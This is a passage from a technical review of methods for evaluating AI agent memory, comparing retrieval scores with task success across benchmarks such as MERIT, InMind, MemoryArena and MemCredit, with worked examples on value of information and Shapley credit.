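If $u$ and $g$ are the same for every system, accuracy rises linearly with $h$, and any retrieval score that follows $h$ closely will correlate almost perfectly with accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' experiment comes close to this case. Excluding retrieval failures, the reader answered between 88% and 92% of questions correctly in all nine systems. This rough estimate of $u$ hardly varies, probably because the reader, the prompt and the questions were always the same. The correlation of 0.98 is therefore good evidence about what happens when only retrieval varies, but not about systems that differ in how well they use what they retrieve.

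In Liu and Zhu's results, agents with similar recall differed in accuracy. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 found almost the same share of the gold documents (78.7% and 78.2%), but GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of questions correctly and Kimi K2.6 only 69.2%. Tongyi DeepResearch found slightly more gold documents than Qwen3.5 (64.2% against 63.0%) but answered fewer questions correctly (52.2% against 55.2%). Such reversals barely affect a correlation over all six agents, because the highest and lowest recall are 27 points apart.

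The table above shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Keyword search was much worse than the other two methods, and the correlation falls only to 0.94 without it, so the result doesn't depend on one bad retriever. But three of the systems have nearly equal precision (21.2%, 21.8% and 22.3%), and their accuracies are 72.2%, 70.1% and 73.3%, so precision at 5 doesn't help much in choosing among them.

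The relevance labels are also a problem, because the judge saw the correct answer when it decided whether a record was relevant. If LoCoMo had a question about where Dana lives now, the judge would know the new address was right and would probably mark the old one irrelevant. The precision in this study therefore reflects knowledge that ordinary relevance labels often lack. A team monitoring a live agent has no answer key to give the judge. Yuan and colleagues also left out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which are meant to trick the reader into a wrong answer.

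The failure labels are less worrying. In a sample of 200 wrong answers, human annotators found 39 utilisation failures and the judge found 31. The judge labelled 16 of the annotators' 39 as retrieval failures, but it also made some mistakes in the other direction. Scaling up by the ratio of 39 to 31 would raise utilisation failures from 4% to 8% of questions to about 5% to 10%, still well below retrieval failures in most of the nine systems.

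### Averages and single questions

The best system in the table has a precision of 29% and an accuracy of 81%. A precision of 29% means that about one and a half records out of five are relevant, and one is often enough for a correct answer. Precision therefore can't be read as the chance of a correct answer. The relationship between precision and accuracy also can't stay linear above a precision of about 40%, where a line fitted to the nine systems reaches 100% accuracy.

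A correlation between averages is also weak evidence about single questions. Suppose two systems each retrieve five records for each of ten questions. Five questions are narrow, such as where Dana lives, and have one relevant record each, so precision on them can't exceed 0.2. The other five are broad, such as which customers complained about late parcels this spring, and have many relevant records.

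| | Narrow questions | Broad questions | Average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Precision 0.20, 5 of 5 correct | Precision 0.60, 2 of 5 correct | 0.40 | 70% |
| System B | Precision 0.08, 2 of 5 correct | Precision 0.40, 1 of 5 correct | 0.24 | 30% |

The better system has higher average precision. But within system A, the questions with higher precision mostly have wrong answers, and the correlation between precision and correctness is −0.65. Someone who checked only the low-precision answers would therefore miss many of the errors.

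Real data on single questions are mixed. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) had two people rate a company's question-answering system on 96 questions about its business documents. Their ratings correlated at 0.35 with word-level recall, the share of the words in the annotators' marked passages that the system retrieved. The correlation was only 0.05 with document-level recall, which gives credit for any passage from the right document. With 96 questions, the first figure is uncertain (95% interval roughly 0.16 to 0.51), but even the upper end is far below 0.98.

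Brabant also explains why correlations from a single system are hard to interpret. A metric that measured only how easy a question is would correlate with the ratings, because easy questions get better answers. But it would give every system the same score, so it would be useless for comparing them. Differences between questions can also hide a real effect, as in system A. Brabant's remedy is to run at least two systems on the same questions, calculate the correlation across systems for each question, and average the results.

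Liu and Zhu's comparison on 366 questions has this kind of design, and retrieval predicted the outcomes of individual questions very well. This was partly because gold documents contain enough to derive the answer, a far stricter condition than coming from the right document. But retrieval predicted failure much better than success. An agent that found no gold document almost always failed, while an agent that found one still failed about a quarter of the time.

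### What goes wrong once retrieval is good

As retrieval improves, a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that better retrieval can't fix. In Yuan and colleagues' figures, utilisation failures make up 8% of errors in the system with the lowest precision and 33% in the one with the highest. The share rises because there are far fewer retrieval failures, while the number of utilisation failures changes little.

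*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) found a similar shift on tasks closer to what agents do. Each of its 400 tasks is an incomplete instruction, such as a request to book "that flight", and the agent has to fill in the details of a tool call from earlier conversations. With weak memory systems, most failures were retrieval misses. Stronger systems had a larger share of failures in which the agent retrieved the evidence but did not use it, though misses were still the most common failure.

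They also measured how far retrieval alone could take the agent, using an F1 score for the details it filled in (100 would mean that every detail was right and none was missing):

| Records the agent received | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| The best result from ordinary retrieval | 30.7 |
| The correct records | 53.8 |

Perfect retrieval raises F1 by 23 points over ordinary retrieval, to 53.8, which is still 46 points short of a perfect score. Shen and colleagues take the 23-point gain as a sign that retrieval is the main bottleneck, but the remaining gap is twice as large. Poor use of memory does not explain all of that gap. Some details never came up in the conversations, and the agent should have filled in the tool's default value. Some reference answers may also be wrong, since human checkers approved only 87% of the conflict resolutions they sampled. The readers in these experiments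 were Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so a current model would probably do better. Still, an F1 of 53.8 suggests that readers do not reliably use the relevant records they get.

LoCoMo's questions may be easier to act on. With a question like "Where does Dana live?", it is clear what to look for in the records, whereas an agent told to "Send Dana the usual order" has to work out that it needs an address, a product and a time of day.

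### When a retrieval score is a good guide

Retrieval scores predict performance when $h$ in the formula varies a lot between systems and $u$ doesn't. Stable facts help because a relevant record is then usually also correct. Direct questions and using the same reader throughout also help. A team choosing between keyword and hybrid search for an assistant that answers questions about past conversations can probably use precision at 5 to pick the better one.

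Using retrieval scores to predict which agent will be better requires more care when the candidates are only a point or two apart, or when the agents are built on different models. A model that is worse at searching but better at reading can make the better agent. When an agent writes its own queries, its retrieval score also partly measures the agent. In Liu and Zhu's study, agents using the same search tool found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the gold documents.

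Facts that change are a bigger problem, because improving retrieval scores can then make $u$ worse. If annotators have marked both of Dana's addresses as relevant, a retriever that returns both gets a higher recall than one that returns only the new address. But returning both also gives the reader a chance to pick the wrong one. StaleBench, a benchmark for outdated memory, found reversed rankings, and MemSyco-Bench, which is relevant to contradictions, reports how many errors arise after retrieval.

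A developer can estimate $u$ by giving the reader the correct records and counting how often it still fails, much as Shen and colleagues did. The resulting success rate is a ceiling on what better retrieval could achieve with the same reader and tasks, provided the agent rarely succeeds without the records.

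## How often does an agent hold the right memory and fail to act on it?

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the reader answered about nine questions in ten correctly when retrieval had not failed. Acting on a record can be harder than answering a question about it. Dana's assistant might give her new address when someone asks for it and still put the old one on a courier form. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark for measuring such failures in agents that call tools.

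### How MERIT works

In MERIT, an agent goes through a series of linked sessions with a simulated user. In one session, the user and the agent agree on a fact, such as the size of a partial refund, and the user tells the agent not to act on it yet. In a later session, the agent has to pay the refund, and nobody repeats the amount. Easy tasks need one fact, medium tasks need several, and hard tasks need the latest version of a fact that the user revised in a session between those two. The tasks cover customer support, IT operations and personal assistance.

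A program checks whether the agent succeeded by reading the final state of a small database. It also checks beforehand that the needed value appears nowhere in the session's inputs or the starting database. A task counts as a success only if the database reaches the right state during that session. Mishra and Mishra added this rule after early runs in which agents paid refunds as soon as they were told about them. The later session then looked successful even though the agent had done nothing in it. In the pilot, agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on memory and 83% to 100% of the others.

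The utilisation rate covers only tasks in which every needed value was in the memory text that the agent received:

$$\text{Utilisation rate} = \frac{\text{tasks with every needed value in the memory text and in the tool calls}}{\text{tasks with every needed value in the memory text}}$$

The ignore rate is one minus this.

### Retrieved in 55 tasks, acted on in 30

In tasks where a fact had been updated, vector similarity search gave the agent (GPT-4.1 mini) the latest value in 55 tasks. The agent acted on it in 30 and failed to in the other 25, an ignore rate of 45%. With a cruder keyword search, the rate was 53%. Mishra and Mishra conclude that better retrieval barely changes the ignore rate. However, with 55 tasks, the 95% interval around 45% runs from about 33% to 58%, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

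The published success rates imply that there were 60 such tasks. In the formula from the previous section, $h$ is therefore 55/60, $u$ is 30/55, and $g$ is zero because the agent can't find the value anywhere else:

$$\text{success} = \frac{55}{60} \times \frac{30}{55} = 0.50$$

Retrieval found the right value 92% of the time, but the agent completed only half the tasks. Judged by recall alone, this memory would seem nearly perfect. The main problem was outdated memory, because the search often returned the old value along with the new one. When the agent received both, it averaged them, asked the user, or picked the old one.

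The program that traces values looks for matching text, so it can miss a value that the agent has reformatted. A human checked 100 episodes and disagreed with the program on seven, each time because the agent had used the value after all. Mishra and Mishra therefore treat their ignore rates as upper bounds. The overcount could be large. Their agreement statistics (93% raw agreement, and 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance) fit a sample in which the program flagged about 14 episodes as ignored and was wrong about half of them. (They also fit a sample in which agents hardly ever used the values, but that would be odd given MERIT's other results.)

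The database provides a second check on the 55 tasks. If the agent had correctly used many of the 25 values it supposedly ignored, more than 30 tasks would have ended in the right state. Only 30 did, so 45% is probably about right as a failure rate, although it includes cases where the agent sensibly asked.

An ignore rate can also be low because the memory has lost values the agent needed. One early version of MERIT's summary memory cut off older text. The agent used every needed value that remained, so its ignore rate was zero, but it completed only 0% to 15% of the tasks with updated facts, depending on the domain. The ignore rate is therefore informative only alongside the share of tasks in which the agent had the needed value.

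### Results by type of memory

Mishra and Mishra then tried three agent models with the same memory systems. These are the success rates on updated facts, in percent, with the range over the three domains:

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay of past sessions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 100 | 90–100 | 80–100 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 70–100 | 90–100 | 90–93 |
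| Vector search | 30–95 | 45–70 | 37–70 |

Vector search also gave erratic results in customer support, where the same system with the same model scored 45%, 90% and 75% with three different random seeds. In the pilot, a hybrid of vector search and the fact store completed 50% to 80% of these tasks, while the fact store alone completed 75% to 100%. The hybrid did worse because the search returned old values that the fact store had overwritten. When Mishra and Mishra planted stale records in the customer-support memories at a rate of 30%, the hybrid's success fell by 25 points, the only statistically significant drop.

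Full replay did well on updated facts because the transcript shows which value came last. It did worse when a task needed several facts at once. In one domain, the agent ignored needed facts in half of these tasks, even with the complete history in view. It typically acted only on the facts closest to the wording of the request.

Each type of memory here is a single implementation, and implementation details can change the results a lot. In IT operations, the fact store's success rate on tasks with several facts was 100% when hand-written patterns extracted the facts and 40% when a language model extracted them.

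A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern in customer support, the only domain in which Mishra and Mishra tested it. It completed every task involving updated facts when it had full replay, the summary or the fact store, but 90% with the hybrid and 75% with vector search. The older models completed 70% to 90% with vector search in that domain, so these results give no sign that the problem disappears as models improve. However, MERIT's sessions are synthetic, its simulated users mostly follow scripts, and each percentage is based on about 20 tasks.

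### What the memory costs

Mishra and Mishra also compare what each memory adds with what it costs. Their cost-adjusted marginal utility is

$$\text{CAMU} = \frac{S_m - S_0}{C_m - C_0}$$

where $S_m$ and $C_m$ are the success rate on memory-dependent tasks and the cost per session with the memory, and $S_0$ and $C_0$ are the same without it. On easy customer-support tasks, the fact store raised success from 0 to 100% and the cost from \$0.00046 to \$0.00066, which works out at roughly 5,000 extra successes per extra dollar (4,839 before rounding). Full replay cost \$0.00126 per session, since the agent rereads everything. In each domain the best memory delivered 2.7 to 3.9 times as much per dollar as full replay.

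These sums are so small that a business would rarely base a choice on them. One wrong refund costs more than thousands of sessions, and CAMU counts a wrong refund the same as no refund.

### When an agent doubts a memory

Mishra and Mishra tested their strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, again only in customer support. Given the full history, it completed 75% of the tasks in which facts had been updated, while every other model completed all of them. In the transcripts, Opus quoted the revised refund correctly but declined to pay it. It noted that the evidence for the new amount "traces back only to my own confirmation messages", which repeated what the customer had claimed, and asked for a supervisor to confirm the amount.

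Holding back may well be good judgment. A customer who talks a support agent into a larger refund over several chats looks much like a fraudster doing the same. If someone claiming to be Dana gives a new address shortly before an expensive delivery, an assistant that checks first has used its memory properly. Yet MERIT would count the undelivered parcel as a failure, and an ignore rate based on tool calls would count the address as ignored.

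Mishra and Mishra use full replay as a control. Full replay leaves nothing out of the agent's context, so if a model still fails on a single updated fact, retrieval is unlikely to be the cause. They recommend judging every memory system relative to the same model's score with full replay. For Opus, that baseline is 75% instead of 100%.

The control detects the problem but may not correct for it exactly, because an agent's doubt depends on what it can see. An agent reading the transcript can see that nobody authorised the refund. A fact store might hold only "agreed refund: \$40", so an agent using it may pay without hesitation, and the store would then score better because it omits a reason to be careful. How often this happens is unknown, since the evidence on doubt comes from a single run of 50 sessions.

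### Supplying the right memory by hand

An agent that fails to act on a memory may never have retrieved it, may have overlooked it in a longer text, or may have read it and ignored it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) separated these cases by giving the agent more and more help.

They tested 16 systems on 1,000 user preferences, each worked into past conversations. For every preference, the agent gets a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and, in a separate session, a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. A language model judges whether the plan takes the allergy into account better than a plan the agent's model makes without memory. Their utilisation rate is the share of preferences the agent acted on in the task, out of those it recalled when asked directly. MERIT's rate is stricter about what the agent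 held, because the value must be in the context when the agent acts.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, acted on about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on only 16.3% with the whole history, but on 54.6% with Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations. Systems were worst at acting on health preferences. They were second worst with therapy and emotional preferences, even though they recalled those best.

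Feng and colleagues then reran all 722 cases in which the Mem0 agent had recalled a preference but not acted on it, this time with the original passage of conversation in the context. If the agent still failed, they stated the preference outright.

| Outcome | Their name for the failure | Share of the 722 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted once it had the passage | Retrieval | 30.7% |
| The agent acted only once it had the stated preference | Comprehension | 53.0% |
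| The agent did not act even then | Application | 16.2% |

Some of the cases labeled "comprehension" may be retrieval failures. Mem0 normally supplies short facts, which are closer to the stated preference than to a raw passage, so the agent might have acted in those cases if Mem0 had retrieved its own short fact. Retrieval could therefore account for much more than 31%.

Outright failure to apply a plain statement is rarer than the headline gap suggests. Based on the published recall rates, the Mem0 agent recalled about 1,800 preferences across the three ways of expressing them. It failed to act on 40% of those, but only about 117, or 6% of the recalled preferences, were application failures. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

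The results are worse in open-ended conversation. *We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MindMem, a memory system for companion characters, and a benchmark with 511 direct questions and 310 situations. In each situation, the user says something ordinary, like feeling low today, and a good reply should reflect the user's history with the character, perhaps by asking about an interview the user had been dreading. When the researchers gave the model exactly the right memories, it answered 96.7% of the questions correctly but used the memories in only 50.7% of the situations. In situations involving personal preferences, it used them in only 20% (7 of 35).

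MindMem itself reached 59.0% in the situations, more than the model got from the correct memories alone. Its reader also receives notes on the state of the relationship and on what the user probably needs, so the score with correct records isn't always a ceiling on what a memory system can achieve. Jia and colleagues examined 100 of MindMem's 127 failures and found the right memory in the reader's input in 64 of them. (They chose the sample to study failures of use, so 64% is not an estimate for all failures.)

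Some of these failures are debatable. A reply passes only if it contains a detail or an action that the model couldn't have got from the user's message alone, so a kind, sensible reply can fail. The automated judge agreed with human annotators on 80% of a sample of such replies, compared with 93% for the direct questions.

Other evidence also suggests that readers do well on direct questions. *DyadMem* (2026) tests 20 language models on long-term work with users. When the models had the right memories, they answered 78.7% to 96.3% of questions correctly. With the full memory pipeline, the average was 47.7% for open-weight models and 57.4% for proprietary ones. Most of that loss happens before the reader receives any memories. Open-weight models stored only 15.1% of what they should have.

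### When the needed fact does not resemble the query

Suppose a user mentions having a cat, and weeks later asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, so the agent should warn the user, but nothing in the question resembles the record about the cat. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces InMind, a benchmark built from 125 pairs like this. Each fact appears in a long history, with 38 sessions between it and the question.

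With the fact placed in its context, GPT-5-mini answered 84.0% of the indirect questions correctly. When a system had to retrieve the fact, the best result was 16.0%. The facts were still stored. When Li and colleagues asked for them directly, most systems recalled over 90% and one recalled all of them. But for the indirect questions, the six memory systems brought the right fact into the context only 0.8% to 12.0% of the time. An agent that could search repeatedly, for up to fifteen steps, did no better, because it had to infer that a cat was relevant before it could search for one.

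InMind is therefore about retrieval more than use, and a retrieval score would show the problem if computed on the right queries. Recall is near perfect on "Do I have any pets?" but near zero on the question about lilies. Labeling is difficult because an annotator has to know that lilies are poisonous to cats to mark the record as relevant.

Li and colleagues also tested an agent without retrieval. A model kept a profile of the user in a file of at most 200 lines, and the agent saw the whole file with every question. This raised correct answers to 68.8%. The approach is limited because, as the history grows, the file has less room for each fact.

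The 16% does not measure how often agents miss such connections in ordinary use. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate pairs because the fact was too similar to the question. The scoring also doesn't penalize needless warnings. The system that reached 16.0% had the fact in its context for only 6.4% of the questions, so some of its correct answers were probably warnings it would have given anyone.

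### MemoryArena and the 40% to 60% claim

Du's survey reports a large difference between remembering and acting. Models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo, the benchmark of questions about long conversations, drop to between 40% and 60% on MemoryArena. Du also reports that replacing an active memory agent with one that relies on a long context cut task completion on MemoryArena from over 80% to about 45%.

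Neither claim matches the results in *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks are chains of dependent steps, such as buying a television, then a soundbar, then a wall mount that has to suit both. Average task success ranged from 12% to 23% across the 12 methods tested. Memory agents also had no large lead over the long-context agent. With the same underlying model, the long-context agent averaged 16%, agents with dedicated memory systems 12% to 15%, and agents with search-based memory 17% to 23%.

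Scores that give partial credit are closer to Du's range. With most methods, agents got between 40% and 60% of the individual purchases in the shopping tasks right. But a task succeeds only if every purchase in the bundle is right. If an agent got each of six purchases right 58% of the time, independently, it would complete only about 4% of the bundles.

He and colleagues do make the general point that agents which nearly max out LoCoMo do badly on their tasks. Jia and colleagues' figures support it better, because they come from the same memory systems on both kinds of test:

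| Memory system | LoCoMo (%) | Situations in which it used the memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 93.7 | 33.9 |
| A-Mem | 93.2 | 34.8 |
| MindMem | 92.0 | 59.0 |
| Mem0 | 85.2 | 29.0 |

MindMem is third on LoCoMo and far ahead in the situations. (Jia and colleagues designed both MindMem and the test with situations, so its lead there may be larger than it would be elsewhere.)

Low scores on MemoryArena don't all come from poor use of memory. He and colleagues gave the long-context agent the correct results of all earlier steps, along with short notes on how to reach them. Success rose from 1% to about 3% in shopping, from 0% to 5% in travel planning, from 6% to 11% in web search and from 26% to 42% in mathematics. They attribute the remaining failures partly to not using memory. But the mathematics problems come from research papers, and an agent may have every earlier lemma and still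 be unable to prove the next one. MERIT can better distinguish failure to use memory from inability to do the task, because its agents could do nearly all of the tasks that needed no memory.

Very hard tasks are also a poor way to choose a memory system. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran the travel tasks with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and several types of memory. Every type scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit for each constraint satisfied.

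## How can a memory's effect on a decision be measured?

An ignore rate doesn't show how much a record matters when the agent does act on it. If Dana's new address is already on the order form, the agent would send her order to the right place even without a record of the address in memory. Measuring the record's effect requires comparing what the agent does with and without it.

### What information is worth

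Decision theorists developed this comparison in the 1960s. Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), defines the value of information as a decision-maker's expected profit with it minus their expected profit without it. In the paper's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. Scaled to dollars, the cost is equally likely to be anything from \$0 to \$96,000, and the lowest rival bid anything from \$0 to \$192,000.

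| What the company knows before bidding | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Neither number | \$27,000 | |
| Its own cost | \$28,000 | \$1,000 |
| The lowest rival bid | \$54,000 | \$27,000 |
| Both | \$56,000 | \$29,000 |

A relevance judge would mark both numbers as relevant to the company's bid. Yet knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the rival bid's range is only twice as wide. According to Howard, the company can do more with the rival bid, since it can go just below it or stay out.

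In 1973, Cooper, the early critic of test collections, similarly proposed judging a search system by how useful its documents are to the person searching.

Information is worth nothing if the decision-maker would do the same thing whatever it turned out to be. It might seem that it could also be worth less than nothing, but the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility. If $U(a)$ is the utility of action $a$ and $x$ is the information, then

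$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid x]\Big]\ \ge\ \max_a\ \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The right side is the result the reasoner expects from the best action without the information. The reasoner could still take that action after learning $x$, so switching only when another action looks better given $x$ can't make the result worse on average.

The theorem holds on average, under the reasoner's own probabilities, so a true record can still mislead an ideal reasoner in one unlucky case. But if parcels repeatedly go astray because of Dana's old address, something is wrong with the reader. It may give old records too much weight or overlook the date. Relevance labels can't show this because they are the same for every reader and never negative.

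### Replaying a decision

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, apply the idea to single records in an agent's memory. They define the decision utility of a record $m$ as

$$U_\pi(m;\, s, S) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q \mid s,\ S\cup\{m\},\ \pi\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q \mid s,\ S,\ \pi\big]$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the decision, $s$ is the situation, $S$ is the set of other records in the context, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. A record therefore has no single utility. Dana's new address is worth a lot when the assistant is filling in a courier form and can otherwise see only the old one, and worth nothing when the assistant is choosing a discount for her.

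To estimate a record's effect on a decision, Guo and colleagues restore the environment to an earlier decision and run the agent from there twice, once with the record in the prompt and once without. Both runs include the same other records in the same order. Across pairs of runs, the method varies those other records by reserving room for the record under test, then filling none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the remaining space with randomly chosen records. The eRAG method, which has the reader answer from one record at a time, covers only the case with no other records, and it doesn't subtract how well the reader would do without any records.

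The replays ran in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores in which an agent might have to find a potato, heat it and put it on a table. ALFWorld is deterministic, so both runs can start from the same state. The agent was Qwen3.6-27B. Its decision scored +1 if it completed the task at that step, −1 if it was impossible or repeated an action that had already failed, and 0 otherwise. A record's measured utility is the difference between the two runs' scores.

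### Most records changed nothing

Guo and colleagues collected 1,041 of these comparisons from 45 tasks. In 86.9% of them the record made no difference, and the average utility was 0.054. The average was 0.176 when something had just gone wrong and 0.029 otherwise. Some difference makes sense, because a record of a failed attempt can stop the agent from repeating it. But the scoring probably exaggerates the difference, because it penalises such repetition.

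Relevance, measured by similarity of meaning, had a rank correlation of −0.011 with utility (95% interval −0.073 to 0.077). Because 86.9% of the utilities were tied at zero, even a perfect ranking would reach a correlation of only about $\sqrt{1-0.869^3} = 0.59$. But ties alone would not reduce a strong correlation to zero, and even the top of the interval is only 13% of that maximum.

The design could have hidden some of the relationship in other ways:

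- The score covers one step. If a record sends the agent to the right cupboard, both runs still score 0 unless the task ends there.
- The published statistics come from removing one record from the full set of candidates, despite the method's varied contexts. A useful record with a duplicate in the set therefore gets a zero.
- Every candidate had already passed a relevance filter. Guo and colleagues sampled candidates at different levels of relevance, but a record that the filter rejected never entered the comparison. Relevance might do little to rank Dana's own records and still be very good at separating them from other customers' records.

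The correlation also depends on the tasks. It was −0.191 in a subset that covered 11 tasks densely and +0.135 in a broader subset of 44 tasks, where the interval was entirely above zero. So the evidence supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that among records a search has already retrieved, relevance is a poor guide to which one will change the agent's next action.

Some records did harm. The published figures imply about 136 non-zero effects, and the average effect is so low that at least 27 of these must have been negative, since no effect can be below −2. A few of the negative effects may be due to chance, because each comparison ran only once and the model's output can vary slightly even with fixed settings. According to the paper's appendix, none of the harmful records was among the five most similar to the situation, which is slight evidence in favour of relevance.

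Guo and colleagues also used measured utilities as the labels for nDCG at 5. A model trained on randomly shuffled utilities scored 0.301, higher than the 0.131 scored by the model trained on the real ones. They concluded that nDCG is uninformative when nearly every label is zero, so using measured utilities as labels doesn't fix the metric here.

### Choosing records by their utility

An agent can't replay every decision before making it, so Guo and colleagues trained a small model to predict a record's utility from features such as its age, type and overlap with records already in the context. The predictions are rough; their rank correlation with the measured utilities is 0.22. The system still selects candidates by relevance, then adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest predicted utility per token. It stops when no remaining record that fits seems worth adding.

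These are the shares of 134 new ALFWorld tasks that the agent completed within 50 steps, for two limits on the length of its memory text:

| How the system chose records | 500 tokens (%) | 750 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 65.7 | 81.3 |
| Vector search | 71.6 | 83.6 |
| MemArbiter, which uses predefined signals | 82.8 | 85.8 |
| MemCredit | 86.6 | 90.3 |

At 500 tokens, MemCredit's lead over keyword search is 28 tasks, far too many to be noise. Its lead over MemArbiter is only five tasks, which could be chance, because Guo and colleagues found that the overall score can change by up to three points when a single run is repeated. MemCredit's 86.6% also comes from the better of its two versions, and the other reached 84.3%.

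Mixing relevance back into the final ranking lowered the result to 78.4%. Relevance seems to be good for gathering candidates but bad for choosing among them, at least when space is tight. Extra space helps keyword search more than it helps MemCredit, presumably because more of the useful records then fit regardless of how they are ranked.

When other models chose the actions and the rest of the system stayed the same, MemCredit still beat keyword search in nearly every combination of model and step limit. Keyword search was slightly ahead only with GPT-5.4 and a limit of 50 steps. This single, small reversal may be chance, but it would also be expected if stronger models need less help ignoring useless records.

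### Two records with the same code

Suppose a courier needs a door code to deliver Dana's parcel, and two records contain it. The delivery succeeds with probability 0.2 if the assistant has neither record and 0.9 if it has either or both. How much does one of the records contribute to the delivery's success?

| Method | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it and leave the other | 0.9 − 0.9 | 0 |
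| Add it to an empty context | 0.9 − 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Shapley share | (0.7 + 0) / 2 | 0.35 |

The Shapley share, from cooperative game theory, is the average gain from adding the record, taken over every order in which the records could be added. This record adds 0.7 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is 0.35. The two records' shares sum to 0.7, the pair's total contribution.

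All three answers are correct, but they suit different decisions. Removal shows whether a developer can safely delete this one record, and here they can. But a developer who tests each record separately and then deletes every record that scored zero will delete both copies, and the success rate will fall to 0.2. Adding each record to an empty context is the right test for choosing which one to retrieve first. The Shapley share divides credit fairly, but no change to the context would change the success rate by 0.35.

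Records can also be worth more together than apart. In Howard's example, a company that knows nothing else gains \$1,000 from knowing its cost, while one that already knows the rival bid gains \$2,000. The note that Dana moved in March is useful only with the two addresses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that MemCredit, which adds one record at a time, may miss records that are useful only together.

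The work needed to compute exact Shapley shares grows quickly with the number of records, because every possible subset needs its own success rate. Five records have 32 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Guo and colleagues mention another system, MeClear, that first screens records by removing them one at a time and then estimates Shapley shares from a sample.

### Memory Worth

Many agents work in settings that nobody can replay. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a much cheaper score called Memory Worth, which needs only two running totals per record. In its simplest form it is

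$$\text{MW}(m) = \frac{\text{successful tasks in which the agent retrieved } m}{\text{all tasks in which the agent retrieved } m}$$

A record that the agent has never retrieved gets 0.5. The totals matter as well as the ratio, because 80 successes in 100 tasks are much better evidence than 8 in 10.

Simsek tested the Memory Worth score in a simulation with 100 records of known utility. The agent retrieved eight records at random for each task. The score's rank correlation with true utility was 0.66 after 2,000 tasks and 0.89 after 10,000. By then, the agent had retrieved each record about 800 times.

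Random retrieval is the easy case. Memory Worth estimates how often tasks succeed when a record is present, but not how often they would have succeeded without it. Both copies of the door code would score 0.9, and so would Dana's preference for afternoons if the search always returned it with them.

Simsek simulated this problem with a useful record (true utility 0.90) and a nearly useless one (0.05). When the agent always retrieved them together, both ended up with an estimated utility of about 0.49. Retrieving the useful one alone in 10% of tasks barely changed this (0.496 against 0.490), and a meaningful gap appeared only at around 30%. Such pairs are common in vector search because it returns similar texts together. In a test with real sentences, a note on how to reverse a Python list and a note on Python lists in general both scored 0.77, although only the first helped with the task.

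Hard tasks also distort the score. In another simulation, the agent retrieved some very useful specialist records only for hard tasks, which usually failed anyway. Memory Worth then had a correlation of −0.33 with true utility, so a developer who used it to clear out bad records would have deleted some of the best ones first. Counting only the hard tasks raised the correlation to +0.14, still far below 0.89.

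Memory Worth detected a record that had gone out of date. In the test with real sentences, the record's score fell from about 0.97 to 0.17 after the facts changed. The score took about 200 tasks to fall below 0.40, Simsek's threshold for a low-value record. The test judged success by matching keywords, and no language model acted on the records, so it gives little indication of how quickly a real agent's failures would accumulate.

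A developer can turn the count into an experiment by leaving a record out of a random fraction of the tasks for which the system would have retrieved it. The difference between the success rates with and without the record estimates its average effect, because random omission doesn't depend on how hard a task is or which other records are usually retrieved with it. The drawback is that some real tasks will fail because the agent wasn't given a record it had stored.

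### Wiping the whole memory

To find out whether memory is worth having at all, a developer can test the whole store at once. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, recommends comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory the developer wipes between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in as familiar work returns. The cost-adjusted measure that Mishra and Mishra use divides this kind of gain by the extra cost. The test has to run over later tasks because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out, an agent must decide what to remember before its later tasks are known.

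A news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which memory gave the newest Claude models a large gain on a series of database questions. In another, on the video game Pokémon Red, the old Sonnet 3.7 filled 413 memory files and won one badge, while Fable 5 kept nine files and won four badges. The game results fit the idea that selective notes are better, but they don't show how much the notes helped, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would presumably have won more badges with any notes. Separating the effect of the notes from that of the model would require running each model with its memory wiped.

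Continual-ARC, a benchmark of small grid puzzles, is closer to that design. Each puzzle type comes back later with new inputs, and an agent that has learned something should need less of its budget of attempts and demonstrations. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, reports that one agent's stored notes reached the model on nearly all of the 175 returns at each of three effort levels. Yet the notes saved almost none of the budget, because they held only general advice. Memory also changed how the agent worked, since at low effort it ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with memory and 15.4 times without it. When the researchers told the agents to keep one runnable program per puzzle type, memory saved between 17% and 62% of the budget that learning could save.

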